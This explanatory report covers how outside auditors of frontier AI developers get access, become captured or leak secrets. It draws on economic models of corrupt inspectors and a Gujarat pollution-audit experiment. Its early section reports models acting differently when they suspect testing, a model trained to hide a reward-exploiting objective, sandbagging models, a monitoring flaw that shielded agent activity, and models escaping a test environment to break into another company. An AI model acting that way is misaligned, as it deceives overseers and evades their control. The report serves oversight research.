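# Protecting AI auditors from capture and developers' secrets from leaks

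## AI auditors, the secrets they see, and how an audit can be corrupted

In a third-party AI audit, an outside person or organisation (the auditor) examines an AI company (the developer) by checking its models, safeguards or claims. Here, a developer is a firm that builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) divides the work into verification, which determines whether a particular claim is true (such as how much computing power a training run used), and evaluation, which measures a model or a company's practices. It defines both as relying on information that the developer does not publish. Similarly, in financial auditing, an accountant reads a firm's private books and publishes an opinion that investors rely on without seeing the books.

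Giving an auditor confidential access creates two risks. The auditor may go easy on the developer, and outsiders have little means of telling because they cannot see what the auditor saw. The auditor may also leak secrets that rivals and hostile governments would like to know. A precaution against one risk can make the other worse. For example, a developer can watch an auditor more closely in its own offices than over the internet, but an auditor who works there for months is likely to befriend the people under inspection and may then be more lenient with them.

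### From querying a model to working among its makers

In the shallowest kind of audit, the auditor sends prompts to a model through the programming interface (API) that customers use and reads the answers. This is usually called black-box access, and most outside evaluators had nothing more at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. Deep access means anything beyond what customers get. A developer can show the auditor the model's chain of thought, which is the working the model writes out before it answers, or supply a version with the safety filters switched off. The next level is access to the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, followed by the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model itself. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The developer can also share training data, logs, source code and records of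 decisions. An embedded auditor has the deepest access, because they work inside the developer's offices or systems for weeks or longer and can question staff.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level. At the first level, an auditor spends a few weeks or months with API access and a limited set of internal documents, which they loosely estimate costs $300,000 to $600,000. This auditor accepts most of what the developer states and would miss deliberate concealment. The second level takes months and a million dollars or more, and adds interviews with staff and access to portions of the training data. Only audits at the third and fourth levels, where the auditor may look at everything and monitors it continuously, aim to catch a developer that is trying to deceive. In January 2026, they judged that neither level was feasible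 yet.

Auditors have reason to want more than a model's answers, because models can recognise a test. Apollo Research is an organisation that tests models for deception. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment it ran with OpenAI on OpenAI's o3 model. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the experimenters deleted passages of its reasoning that speculated it was under evaluation, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. An ordinary customer cannot edit a model's reasoning like this. Reading the reasoning is not enough either. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, internal activity pointed to awareness of a test 6.5% of the time, but the model wrote down such a suspicion only 0.8% of the time. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants deeper access, but the o3 result makes it hard to be confident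 in black-box tests.

Other risks lie in the company around the model, and an auditor who only queries the model may never find them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that METR, a model-testing organisation, found while working inside Anthropic. Changing one setting caused the monitoring system to misclassify the activity of Anthropic's internal AI agents, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR thought the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Tests can also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly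 before release could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

Documents alone may not help auditors much. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He thinks auditors primarily need access to people.

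### The search for a planted objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic directly tested the value of depth in what they called an auditing game. One group trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. Four other teams, who did not know the objective, then tried to find it.

The objective exploited a common training method, in which a second model, the reward model, scores a language model's answers and the language model learns to produce whatever scores well. Reward models have quirks, and a language model can learn to exploit them instead of helping the user. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The experimenters first trained the model on invented documents describing about fifty such quirks, including that reward models supposedly give higher scores to answers with film recommendations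 or needless decimal places. They then trained it to exploit most of these quirks, but held back a few to test whether it had learned a general aim or only a set of habits. They also trained it to conceal what it was doing.

*AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. They add that most third-party auditors also have only query access.

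The result is suggestive, though it rests on very few teams. The losing team lacked both the weights and the data, so the game cannot separate their effects. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data. This is plausible because the experimenters had planted the quirks through documents in that data. A real developer's training data might contain nothing so explicit, and an auditor who searched it might find less.

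Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. In the original experiment, two querying tricks had drawn out some information. Getting the model to write the user's side of a conversation worked in 1.2% of samples, and getting it to complete a passage about an oddly behaved assistant worked in 11.4%. Both tricks almost entirely failed on the rebuilt model, as did an automated interrogator, even when the experimenters told it the secret. However, they found a pattern of activity inside the model that appeared where the model was exploiting a quirk. They ran no new contest between teams and say they do not know whether the pattern would have led an auditor to the objective.

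A second game concerned sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. According to *AuditBench*, black-box access was also not enough to identify the sandbagging models in that game. The game had ten models and one team of auditors, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that such a design cannot yield detection rates. Together, the two games give good reason to doubt an audit for hidden aims that relies on queries alone, but they cannot show how much each further kind of access adds.

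### What a developer has to lose

A deeper audit shows the auditor more of what the developer would rather keep private. Much of this is trade secrets, which are valuable information that a firm takes reasonable measures to keep confidential. Privacy law covers some of the rest. Charnock and colleagues distinguish explicit knowledge, such as the details of a development process, from tacit knowledge, such as the way engineers approach a security problem. The distinction affects how a secret would get out, since explicit knowledge can leak in a file but tacit knowledge leaves with the people who have learned it.

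| What the developer protects | Who would want it | How it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | States and criminals who want the model without its safeguards; rival developers | As a file; nobody can memorise billions of numbers |
| Training methods | Rival developers at home and abroad | Code as a file; what worked and what failed, in memory |
| Unreleased capabilities | Rivals planning their own releases; investors; people hoping to misuse the capability | Usually in memory, since one sentence may be enough; full test results as a file |
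| Security arrangements | Anyone planning to break in or to evade monitoring | Passwords and plans as a file; a single weakness in memory |
| Customer data | Criminals, intelligence services, the customers' own competitors | In bulk as a file; one striking conversation in memory |

A developer has decent ways to stop auditors from taking files. It can make them use its own computers, log what they do and screen whatever they take out. It is harder to control what auditors remember, and an embedded auditor will pick up things that nobody meant to show. Charnock and colleagues mention overheard conversations, and employees who say more in an informal chat than they would through formal channels. To reduce this risk, a developer can keep auditors away from unrelated work, bind them to confidentiality, and impose a cooling-off period during which they may not join a competitor. With strict enough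 terms, Charnock and colleagues argue, an auditor could be a smaller risk in some respects than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival. This comparison leaves out that the same auditor may serve several competing developers at once. Brundage and colleagues note the concern that information could leak from one to another, and METR has already worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

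### How an auditor comes to favour the developer

The plainest way to corrupt an audit is bribery, in which the developer gives the auditor something in return for a particular finding. For example, a developer might promise an auditor company shares if the report leaves out a failure of the developer's monitoring system. A rule against this is easy to write. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that embedded evaluators accept no payment or other reward that depends on what they find.

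A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could bias an auditor, whether or not it does. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free credits to use OpenAI's models in its experiments. METR (2026) estimates that METR used about $400,000 worth of these credits. Although METR disclosed the arrangement and spent the credits on the investigation itself, it still depended on the company under investigation for a costly resource.

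Capture is a lasting bias in an inspector's judgement towards the inspected party. It can develop without a bribe, through familiarity alone. Chiodo described to Krywko how embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go to the Friday drinks and enjoy them, until the staff they ought to criticise are almost friends. In the same article, Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both were making predictions, since METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer only in March 2026, too recently for a lasting bias to be visible.

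An auditor who wants to examine a company's next model has a reason to avoid offending the company, even without financial or personal ties to it. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators rely on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funds. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers supplied their most capable internal models and approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so a developer that disliked one edition could decline to take part in the next, and METR would know this while writing. Nothing suggests that METR softened the report, but the pressure would remain even if METR banned gifts and moved its staff to other work every few months.

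### How a secret gets out

An auditor might leak secrets by accident, for example by leaving an access key in a public code repository or publishing a test result that lets a rival work out what an unreleased model does. Keys are a particular weakness of remote audits, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a leaked key can stay valid for months.

Theft is deliberate taking, either by the auditor or by an outsider who breaks in through the auditor's network. With enough access, an intruder could copy the weights, strip out safety controls or plant a hidden trigger in the model. Thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues cite these cases as examples of weak security inside the developers themselves, and think there are probably more.

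An auditor who learned a secret properly can still misuse it for gain, for example by trading shares on news of an unreleased model, or by joining a competitor and using the first developer's methods there. Neither requires taking files out of the building, so the developer may find nothing unusual in its logs.

Disclosure in the public interest is also deliberate, but the person's purpose is to warn others of a danger or expose misconduct. People will disagree about which disclosures qualify. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team for mishandling sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to Korbak, the company told him orally that it dismissed him for the way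 he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. OpenAI cited a pattern of violations but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR. The three deny having leaked to the press concerns about the monitoring of a new model. An outsider cannot say who is right because so little is on the record. But the dispute shows how an employee's ordinary work with an auditor can look like a breach of confidence to the other side, unless the two sides have agreed beforehand on what staff may say.

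### The position in December 2026

These questions are urgent because developers are now bringing in auditors. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have told the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). In November, OpenAI announced embedded pilots with four organisations, on terms that look much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised (NPR, 2026, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, that requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year. A company that hires its own auditor chooses it and will normally pay it, which is known as a client-pays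 audit. Contracts for this work have so far been individual and mostly confidential, and the field has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. The terms the first auditors accept on pay, access and publication may well become the custom for later ones.

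## Economic models of collusion and leaks

Economists have modelled corruptible inspectors since the 1970s, mostly police officers, tax collectors and pollution inspectors. In these models, an inspector weighs the gain from a false report against the chance of being caught and what they would then lose. AI auditors differ from tax collectors in many ways, but the models help to work out what a rule on pay, renewal or rotation would change, and under what conditions it would fail.

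### High pay and forfeitable bonds

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered how to keep enforcers from taking bribes. One answer is to pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal hurts. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture 2*, gives the arithmetic and lists auditors among the enforcers it covers. An enforcer earns a wage w and could earn v in another job. If he takes a bribe b, there is a probability p that someone detects it, in which case he has only the outside wage v. Otherwise he keeps both the wage and the bribe. Honesty is at least as profitable as corruption when w ≥ pv + (1 − p)(b + w), which rearranges to:

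w − v ≥ b(1 − p)/p

The premium needed to deter a bribe rises steeply as detection becomes less likely. For a $100,000 bribe, the job must pay $100,000 above the outside wage if detection is 50% likely, $400,000 if it is 20% likely, and $1.9 million if it is 5% likely. Without any checking, high pay does not deter bribes, because the enforcer is never at risk of losing it.

Becker and Stigler also considered having the enforcer post a bond at the start, which he forfeits if caught. This gives him something to lose without raising his pay, but he must have the money. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) assumes for a similar reason that no fine can exceed an offender's wealth. A small testing organisation could not post a bond large enough to matter to a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If a donor posted it instead, the auditor would have less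 to lose.

Pay also affects who applies. Burguet, Ganuza and Montalvo (2016), in *The microeconomics of corruption*, describe a model by Besley and McLaren in which some applicants are honest and others are not. A high enough wage deters even the dishonest ones from taking bribes. A market wage attracts both kinds, and the employer fires the dishonest ones as it catches them. Below the market wage, only dishonest people apply, since only they can make up the difference with bribes, and firing one is pointless because the replacement will also be dishonest. The last case is too pessimistic for AI auditing, where some people accept lower pay because they care about safety. But a badly paid auditor who hopes for a job at the developer fits the model quite well.

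### Favours that outsiders cannot see

Paying the inspector well does not help much if the inspected party can secretly pay more. Tirole analysed this problem in a 1986 article and in a plainer working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985). His model has a principal who wants information (in an AI audit, the public or a regulator), a supervisor who collects it (the auditor) and an agent whose work the supervisor checks (the developer).

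If the principal can see every payment, it can pay the supervisor a flat fee, which gives the supervisor no reason to lie, and reward or punish the agent according to the report. This fails if the agent can secretly reward the supervisor. In Tirole's example, an engineer samples a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces. If the worker loses pay for each reported fault, both gain when the engineer under-reports faults and the worker shares the money saved. When the principal has no other sign of quality, the report is worthless and there is no point in hiring the engineer. The report keeps some value if the principal later observes something related to the truth and can tie the supervisor's pay to it. For an AI auditor, that later evidence might be an incident that a sound audit should have predicted.

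Tirole expected most hidden rewards to be something other than money. His examples include defence contractors hiring the civil servants they have dealt with, workers keeping the peace for a lenient foreman, and affection and respect. Even when the principal sees such a reward, its purpose is hard to prove, because the contractor can always say it hired the official for his talent. A developer that gives a friendly auditor access to its next model could similarly say it chose the auditor for its skill.

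No court will enforce these bargains, so an auditor who has softened a report must trust the developer to return the favour later. Repeated dealings solve this problem, because each side would lose future favours by cheating. Tirole concluded that organisations may want to keep such relationships short, and he read the use of outside consultants and mobile civil servants as evidence that they do. This is the main theoretical argument for rotation. He also noted that a sense of honour, or reluctance to hurt someone face to face, can sustain collusion even in a short relationship, so rotation would weaken collusion without eliminating it.

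In Tirole's original model, preventing collusion is always worth the cost. Burguet and colleagues report several later models in which it is not. If supervisors differ in honesty and the principal cannot tell them apart, deterring the worst of them may cost more than their corruption does. If supervisors can forge evidence, the principal may do better to tolerate some bribery than to create opportunities for extortion.

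A supervisor can also collude without writing anything false. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes an agreement to misreport from an agreement to stop monitoring. An AI auditor who never asks for the logs that would show a failure can write a report in which every sentence is true. To catch this, a second auditor would need to know what the first asked for as well as what they concluded.

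### Rewards for finding faults

A regulator might instead pay inspectors for the violations they report. *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) models this with an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution. The factory chooses how much to pollute, and the inspector chooses how hard to look. If the inspector finds a violation, the two may agree on a bribe.

In the version that Burguet and colleagues set out, the factory owes a tax t on each unit of reported pollution, and the inspector earns a reward r for reporting it. The authorities discover a bribe with probability θ and then fine the inspector an amount f. The two can agree on a bribe whenever

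t(1 − θ) > r + θf

The left side is what the factory gains from concealment, and the right side is what concealment costs the inspector. Suppose the tax is $100, the fine is $100 and the chance of discovery is 20%. The factory will pay a bribe of up to $80. With a reward of $10, the inspector needs at least $30, and if they split the difference the bribe is $55. Doubling the reward to $20 raises the bribe to $60, and the inspector still reports nothing. Bribery stops only when the reward reaches $60.

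Even a small increase in the reward can help a little. Bardhan (1997) explains that a higher bribe makes pollution more expensive, so the factory pollutes less. A higher penalty on the inspector can instead increase pollution, because it makes bribes less profitable and so gives the inspector less reason to look for pollution. Similarly, an AI auditor that faces heavy penalties for concealing flaws, but none for missing them, would be safest not looking very hard.

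Mookherjee and Png concluded that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate it. Their conclusion depends on two assumptions. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the model allows fines larger than real inspectors could pay. Burguet and colleagues add that eliminating bribery may cost too much if the authorities cannot distinguish a bribed inspector from one who failed to find the evidence. The second problem is serious for AI auditing, since a competent and honest auditor can easily miss a hidden flaw in an AI model.

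Rewards for findings also encourage false findings. Polinsky and Shavell stress that deterrence depends on how much worse the guilty fare than the innocent. If an offender expects to pay $1,000 and an innocent person expects to lose $200 to false accusations or extortion, breaking the law costs only $800 extra. A developer that expects auditors to exaggerate flaws whatever it does has less reason to fix the real ones. The open letter on embedded evaluators would prohibit any pay that depends on findings, which would avoid this problem but give up the extra effort that rewards might encourage.

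### Future business and shopping for verdicts

Unlike public inspectors, certifiers sell their verdicts, and a certificate is worth buying only if people believe it. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) derives the conditions under which reputation keeps a certifier honest. A captured certifier gains once but loses later business when customers stop trusting it, so it stays honest only if its future profits are worth more than the bribe. Suppose a certifier makes $1 million a year and discounts future income at 10% a year, so its future business is worth $10 million. If competition halves its profit, that value falls to $5 million, and a smaller bribe will tempt it.

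Strausz therefore finds that honest certification requires high prices, sometimes higher than an ordinary monopolist would charge, and that the market tends towards a single certifier. Cheap AI audits and many competing auditors would leave each auditor with less to lose from dishonesty, though a regulator may find both attractive. A single dominant auditor, however, would have nobody independent to check it.

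The argument also assumes that the customers want accuracy. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) finds that a certifier's profit rises with its reputation for accuracy only up to a point. Beyond that, a stronger reputation can drive away sellers of poor products, so a certifier may deliberately provide less information. An AI auditor known for finding every problem might lose the developers that most need an audit.

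Developers could also get a misleading verdict from honest auditors. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model companies that ask several agencies to rate their debt and buy only the best rating. They find that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than one. For example, suppose an honest auditor has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw and giving a clean report. A developer that hires two such auditors and publishes only the better report has a 51% chance of getting a clean one (1 − 0.7²), if the auditors' errors are independent.

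Sceptical readers would allow for this, but Bolton and colleagues assume that some investors take ratings at face value. They also predict that agencies will understate risk more in booms than in recessions. Economists have since looked for these effects in credit-rating data. Bolton and colleagues propose making the company pay before it sees the proposed rating and requiring publication of every rating. An AI developer would similarly pay each auditor in advance and could not withhold a report it disliked.

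### An illustrative auditor with $10 million at stake

The following example applies these ideas to a client-pays audit. All its figures are illustrative. Future engagements with one developer are worth $10 million to the auditor. The developer renews the contract with 90% probability after a good report and 50% after a bad one. An auditor who has found a serious problem can therefore gain $4 million, on average, by shading the report:

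(0.9 − 0.5) × $10 million = $4 million

Suppose an auditor caught shading loses $20 million in fines and business from other clients. If the probability of being caught is p, the expected penalty is p × $20 million, which offsets the $4 million gain only if p is at least 20%. This assumes the shading is discovered after renewal, so the auditor keeps the $4 million. If detection came early enough to cancel the gain, as in Becker and Stigler's model, about 17% would be enough.

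The smaller the penalty, the more likely detection must be to deter the auditor. If the auditor has only $5 million to lose, detection must be 80% likely, and if they have only $3 million to lose, even certain detection will not deter them.

Central assignment means a third party, such as a regulator, chooses the auditor and pays them from a common fund. If the developer has no influence over renewal, a favorable report no longer brings in more work, and the $4 million gain disappears. If the regulator listens to the developer's complaints, some of the gain remains. For example, if renewal is 85% likely after a favorable report and 75% likely after an unfavorable one, shading is worth $1 million, and deterring it requires a 5% chance of detection. The regulator could also make renewal depend on accuracy, so that auditors win future work by reporting honestly.

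Back-checks, in which a second inspector independently repeats the inspection, leave the temptation at $4 million but raise the chance of detection. If a back-check exposes a shaded report half the time, the regulator must check 40% of audits to reach a 20% chance of detection. Hiding from the developer which audits were checked may also help. Burguet and colleagues describe a model by Pechlivanos in which the principal does best to conceal from the firm whether the supervisor's decision was reviewed. A firm that gets a bad result then cannot be sure that the supervisor broke their bargain.

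The effect of a fixed term depends on what follows it. A single term with no renewal removes the $4 million, though other rewards may replace it. If a favorable report raises the chance of a later $2 million consulting contract by 40 percentage points, shading is still worth $800,000. A guaranteed four-year term with an option to renew only postpones the problem. The auditor can write critical reports in the early years with little fear of losing the contract, but still has just as much reason to shade the last report before renewal.

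False alarms raise all of these thresholds. Two competent teams can disagree about a model in good faith, and a regulator may mistake an honest error for shading. If honest auditors face a 10% chance of the penalty, those who shade must face at least 30%, because only the 20-point difference deters them. Polinsky and Shavell's point about innocent people therefore applies to auditors too. It suggests reserving heavy penalties for clear misconduct, such as suppressing a test result, instead of punishing auditors whenever their results differ from those of a back-check.

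The example also assumes that auditors know the odds and respond to them. *Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) reviews field evidence and finds that corruption responds to incentives, but that the effects of reforms often fade as officials find ways around them. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested changes to assignment, pay and back-checks together. No comparable evidence exists for AI auditors, who do not yet know how often anyone will check their work or what penalty would follow.

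A captured auditor who has worked beside a developer's engineers for a year may sincerely believe their explanations. A $20 million penalty will not deter this auditor from shading the findings, because they do not think they are doing it. A back-check could still expose the error, and a replacement auditor could still bring a fresh view, so the case for both is stronger than their deterrent effect alone suggests.

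### Leaks and the number of people who know

The standard models of corruption cover false reports but not leaked secrets. A simple probability model is enough to start with. Suppose each person with access leaks with probability p in a given year, independently of the others. Each keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, and all n of them keep it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

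1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.5% (an illustration, not an estimate), the chance is about 9.5% a year for 20 people and 18% for 40. At such low probabilities, doubling the number of people almost doubles the risk.

The formula assumes that staff members leak independently, which is questionable. One intrusion into an auditor's network could expose everything its staff hold, however many they are. If there is also a 5% annual chance of such an intrusion, the total risk of a leak becomes 14% for 20 people and 22% for 40. The risk is higher in both cases, but halving the team now reduces it by less. A larger team might also be riskier than the formula implies. A leaker is harder to identify among 40 suspects than among 20 and may feel safer, so p could rise with n.

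### Rotation against secrecy

Rotation increases the number of people who learn a developer's secrets. If an auditor replaces a ten-seat team every two years, 50 people learn them in a decade, compared with 20 if it replaces the team every five years. How much this raises the risk of a leak depends on what happens when someone leaves. The table shows the chance of at least one leak in ten years under three assumptions, with p still at 0.5%.

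| When a person might leak | New team every two years | New team every five years |
|---|---|---|
| Only while they have access, at 0.5% a year | 39% | 39% |
| Once, with a 0.5% chance per person | 22% | 9.5% |
| At 0.5% a year from first access to the end of the decade | 78% | 53% |

In the first row, rotation makes no difference, because ten people have access at any time under either schedule. This row reasonably describes secrets that leave as files, such as model weights, if the developer cancels access promptly and nobody has kept a copy. The third row better describes secrets that people remember, because former auditors accumulate. After ten years of rotation every two years, there are 40 former auditors as well as the ten still working.

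Rotation therefore conflicts with secrecy mainly because auditors remember what they learned after they leave. The conflict is less severe for secrets that go out of date. If a training method is worth stealing for only two years after an auditor leaves, the figures in the third row fall to 59% and 45%. A cooling-off period covering those two years would reduce the risk further, although it could not stop a former auditor from talking.

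Rotation can also lower the quality of audits. Bardhan notes that frequent moves discourage officials from learning the job and may encourage them to take as much as they can in a short posting. Transfers also give superiors a way to remove an honest official who is causing trouble. A developer with influence over the rotation schedule could likewise use it to remove a persistent auditor.

Replacing an auditor may achieve little if the new one inherits too much from the old. Burguet and colleagues discuss a model by Choi and Thum in which officials demand bribes for licences that firms must renew. Replacing the official clearly helps if the new one cannot tell which firms held a licence before, but the effect is ambiguous if they can. The parallel with auditing is loose, but a new auditor also needs much of the predecessor's knowledge to be useful, and that knowledge may come with the predecessor's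 assumptions about whom to trust.

Other protections against capture differ in how much they raise the risk of leaks. Central assignment need not expose secrets to more people, provided the regulator does not send a new team every year. Back-checks expose them to more people, since the second inspectors must see much of what the first ones saw. Adding ten back-checkers to a group of 20 raises the annual chance of a leak from 9.5% to 14% at p = 0.5%. A regulator could limit the increase by giving back-checkers only the evidence for a few important claims.

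It could also rotate a small, vetted pool of auditors among several developers. This would break up long relationships without constantly bringing in new people, but each auditor would know several competitors' secrets. The formula counts only how many people know a secret, so it would leave out the greater damage each of them could do.

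## Experiments on bribery, rotation and auditor pay

Economic theory predicts that auditors will report more honestly if the firm they inspect neither chooses nor pays them, and if somebody checks their work. The best test so far took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to change how auditors were hired, paid and checked at half of 473 factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Laboratory experiments, mostly with students, have tested rotation, disclosure and other rules on a smaller scale.

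### Pollution audits in Gujarat before the reform

In 1995, farmers sued the Gujarat state government for letting factories dump effluent into an irrigation canal. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that supported the later experiment, recounts that the state's High Court responded by ordering outside audits of polluting plants. These supplemented inspections by the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator.

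Gujarat's scheme had strict safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant still chose its next auditor, so a firm known for leniency could easily replace a client it lost through rotation.

The low prices suggest that some auditors did little work. A thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800). Plants that disclosed a payment had paid 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. An auditor could not have taken all the required measurements for 10,000. The regulator distrusted the reports and barely used them, so manufacturers went to court to have the audits abolished. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2016),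 the court ruled in 2010 that the audits would stay and that the regulator had to act on them.

### The four parts of the reform

The researchers took all the eligible plants they could identify around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly moved 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

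- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to accept the result.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a common pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. They repeated 20% of the readings.
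- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year only, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per plant. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The colleges held a different class of licence and could not audit these plants, so they had no business to win by pleasing the plants. Auditors knew in advance that 20% of visits would be checked. If the draws were independent, an auditor making ten visits would have an 89% chance of at least one check (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

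### What auditors reported and how plants responded

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, so they could compare audit reports with independent measurements under both systems. The table shows the results for particulates, the soot and dust from a boiler's chimney.

| Particulate readings | In auditors' reports | In back-checks |
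|---|---|---|
| Old system: above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system: just below it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| New system: just below it | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors had apparently invented readings low enough to pass but high enough to look plausible. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors still reported far more particulate readings just under the limit than the back-checkers did, so some false reporting continued.

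Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on the new system attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, to 0.11, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were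 genuine.

Accurate audits reduced pollution mainly at plants far above the legal limit, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. These plants faced the greatest risk of punishment if auditors reported accurately. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit.

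### Why the experiment cannot credit any single part

Plants in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of the changes would probably have failed alone. Becker and Stigler's model implies that higher pay would do little without checks. If the plant still chooses the auditor, back-checks provide only a weak incentive, because a reputation for leniency continues to bring in work. An auditor paid less than the measurements cost will be tempted to skip them, even if the plant did not choose the auditor.

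A regulator that adopts half of the package might therefore get most of the benefit or almost none.

The evidence for the separate effects of the accuracy bonus and the back-checks is weaker. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but it began at every plant in the new system at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Back-checks also seemed to have an effect of their own. When auditors discovered that the researchers had begun checking plants under the old system too, their reports on those plants became more accurate. Both findings suggest that detection mattered, but neither fully separates its effect from those of the other changes.

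### The scheme after the experiment

The regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but needed the High Court's permission and did not start until January 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to plants, which pay a fixed fee. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the experimenters' research network, J-PAL, neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits a plant.

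In 2019, 3ie reported that the regulator had still not introduced back-checks, and that officials were reviewing audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie could not establish the reason, but suggested a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Without back-checks, the regulator also could not pay auditors for accuracy, as the experiment had. The permanent scheme therefore lacks the parts that would catch a false report, and nobody has tested whether the rest works without them.

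In 2022, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, which audits public bodies, published a worrying review of 26 audit reports from the scheme. Only six included the plant's total emissions, and five of those totals were wrong. Some readings disagreed with the regulator's own inspections or with automatic sensors, and the regulator had not asked the auditors about missing data. The state government had also abolished 223 of the regulator's posts in 2018. These findings do not prove that auditors had gone back to inventing readings. The review covered large sites such as power stations and refineries, and honest mistakes could explain the discrepancies, though back-checks could have shown whether they did.

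Other Indian authorities have also taken more interest in random assignment than in back-checks. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) planned to select auditors at random and pay them itself, but 3ie found that the board had not carried out the plan by 2019. National rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) now require random assignment. They also prohibit auditors from accepting gifts and treat unauthorised disclosure of a plant's information as misconduct. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They require an agency to monitor auditors' performance, but do not list repeat measurements among its duties.

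### Rotation in bribery games

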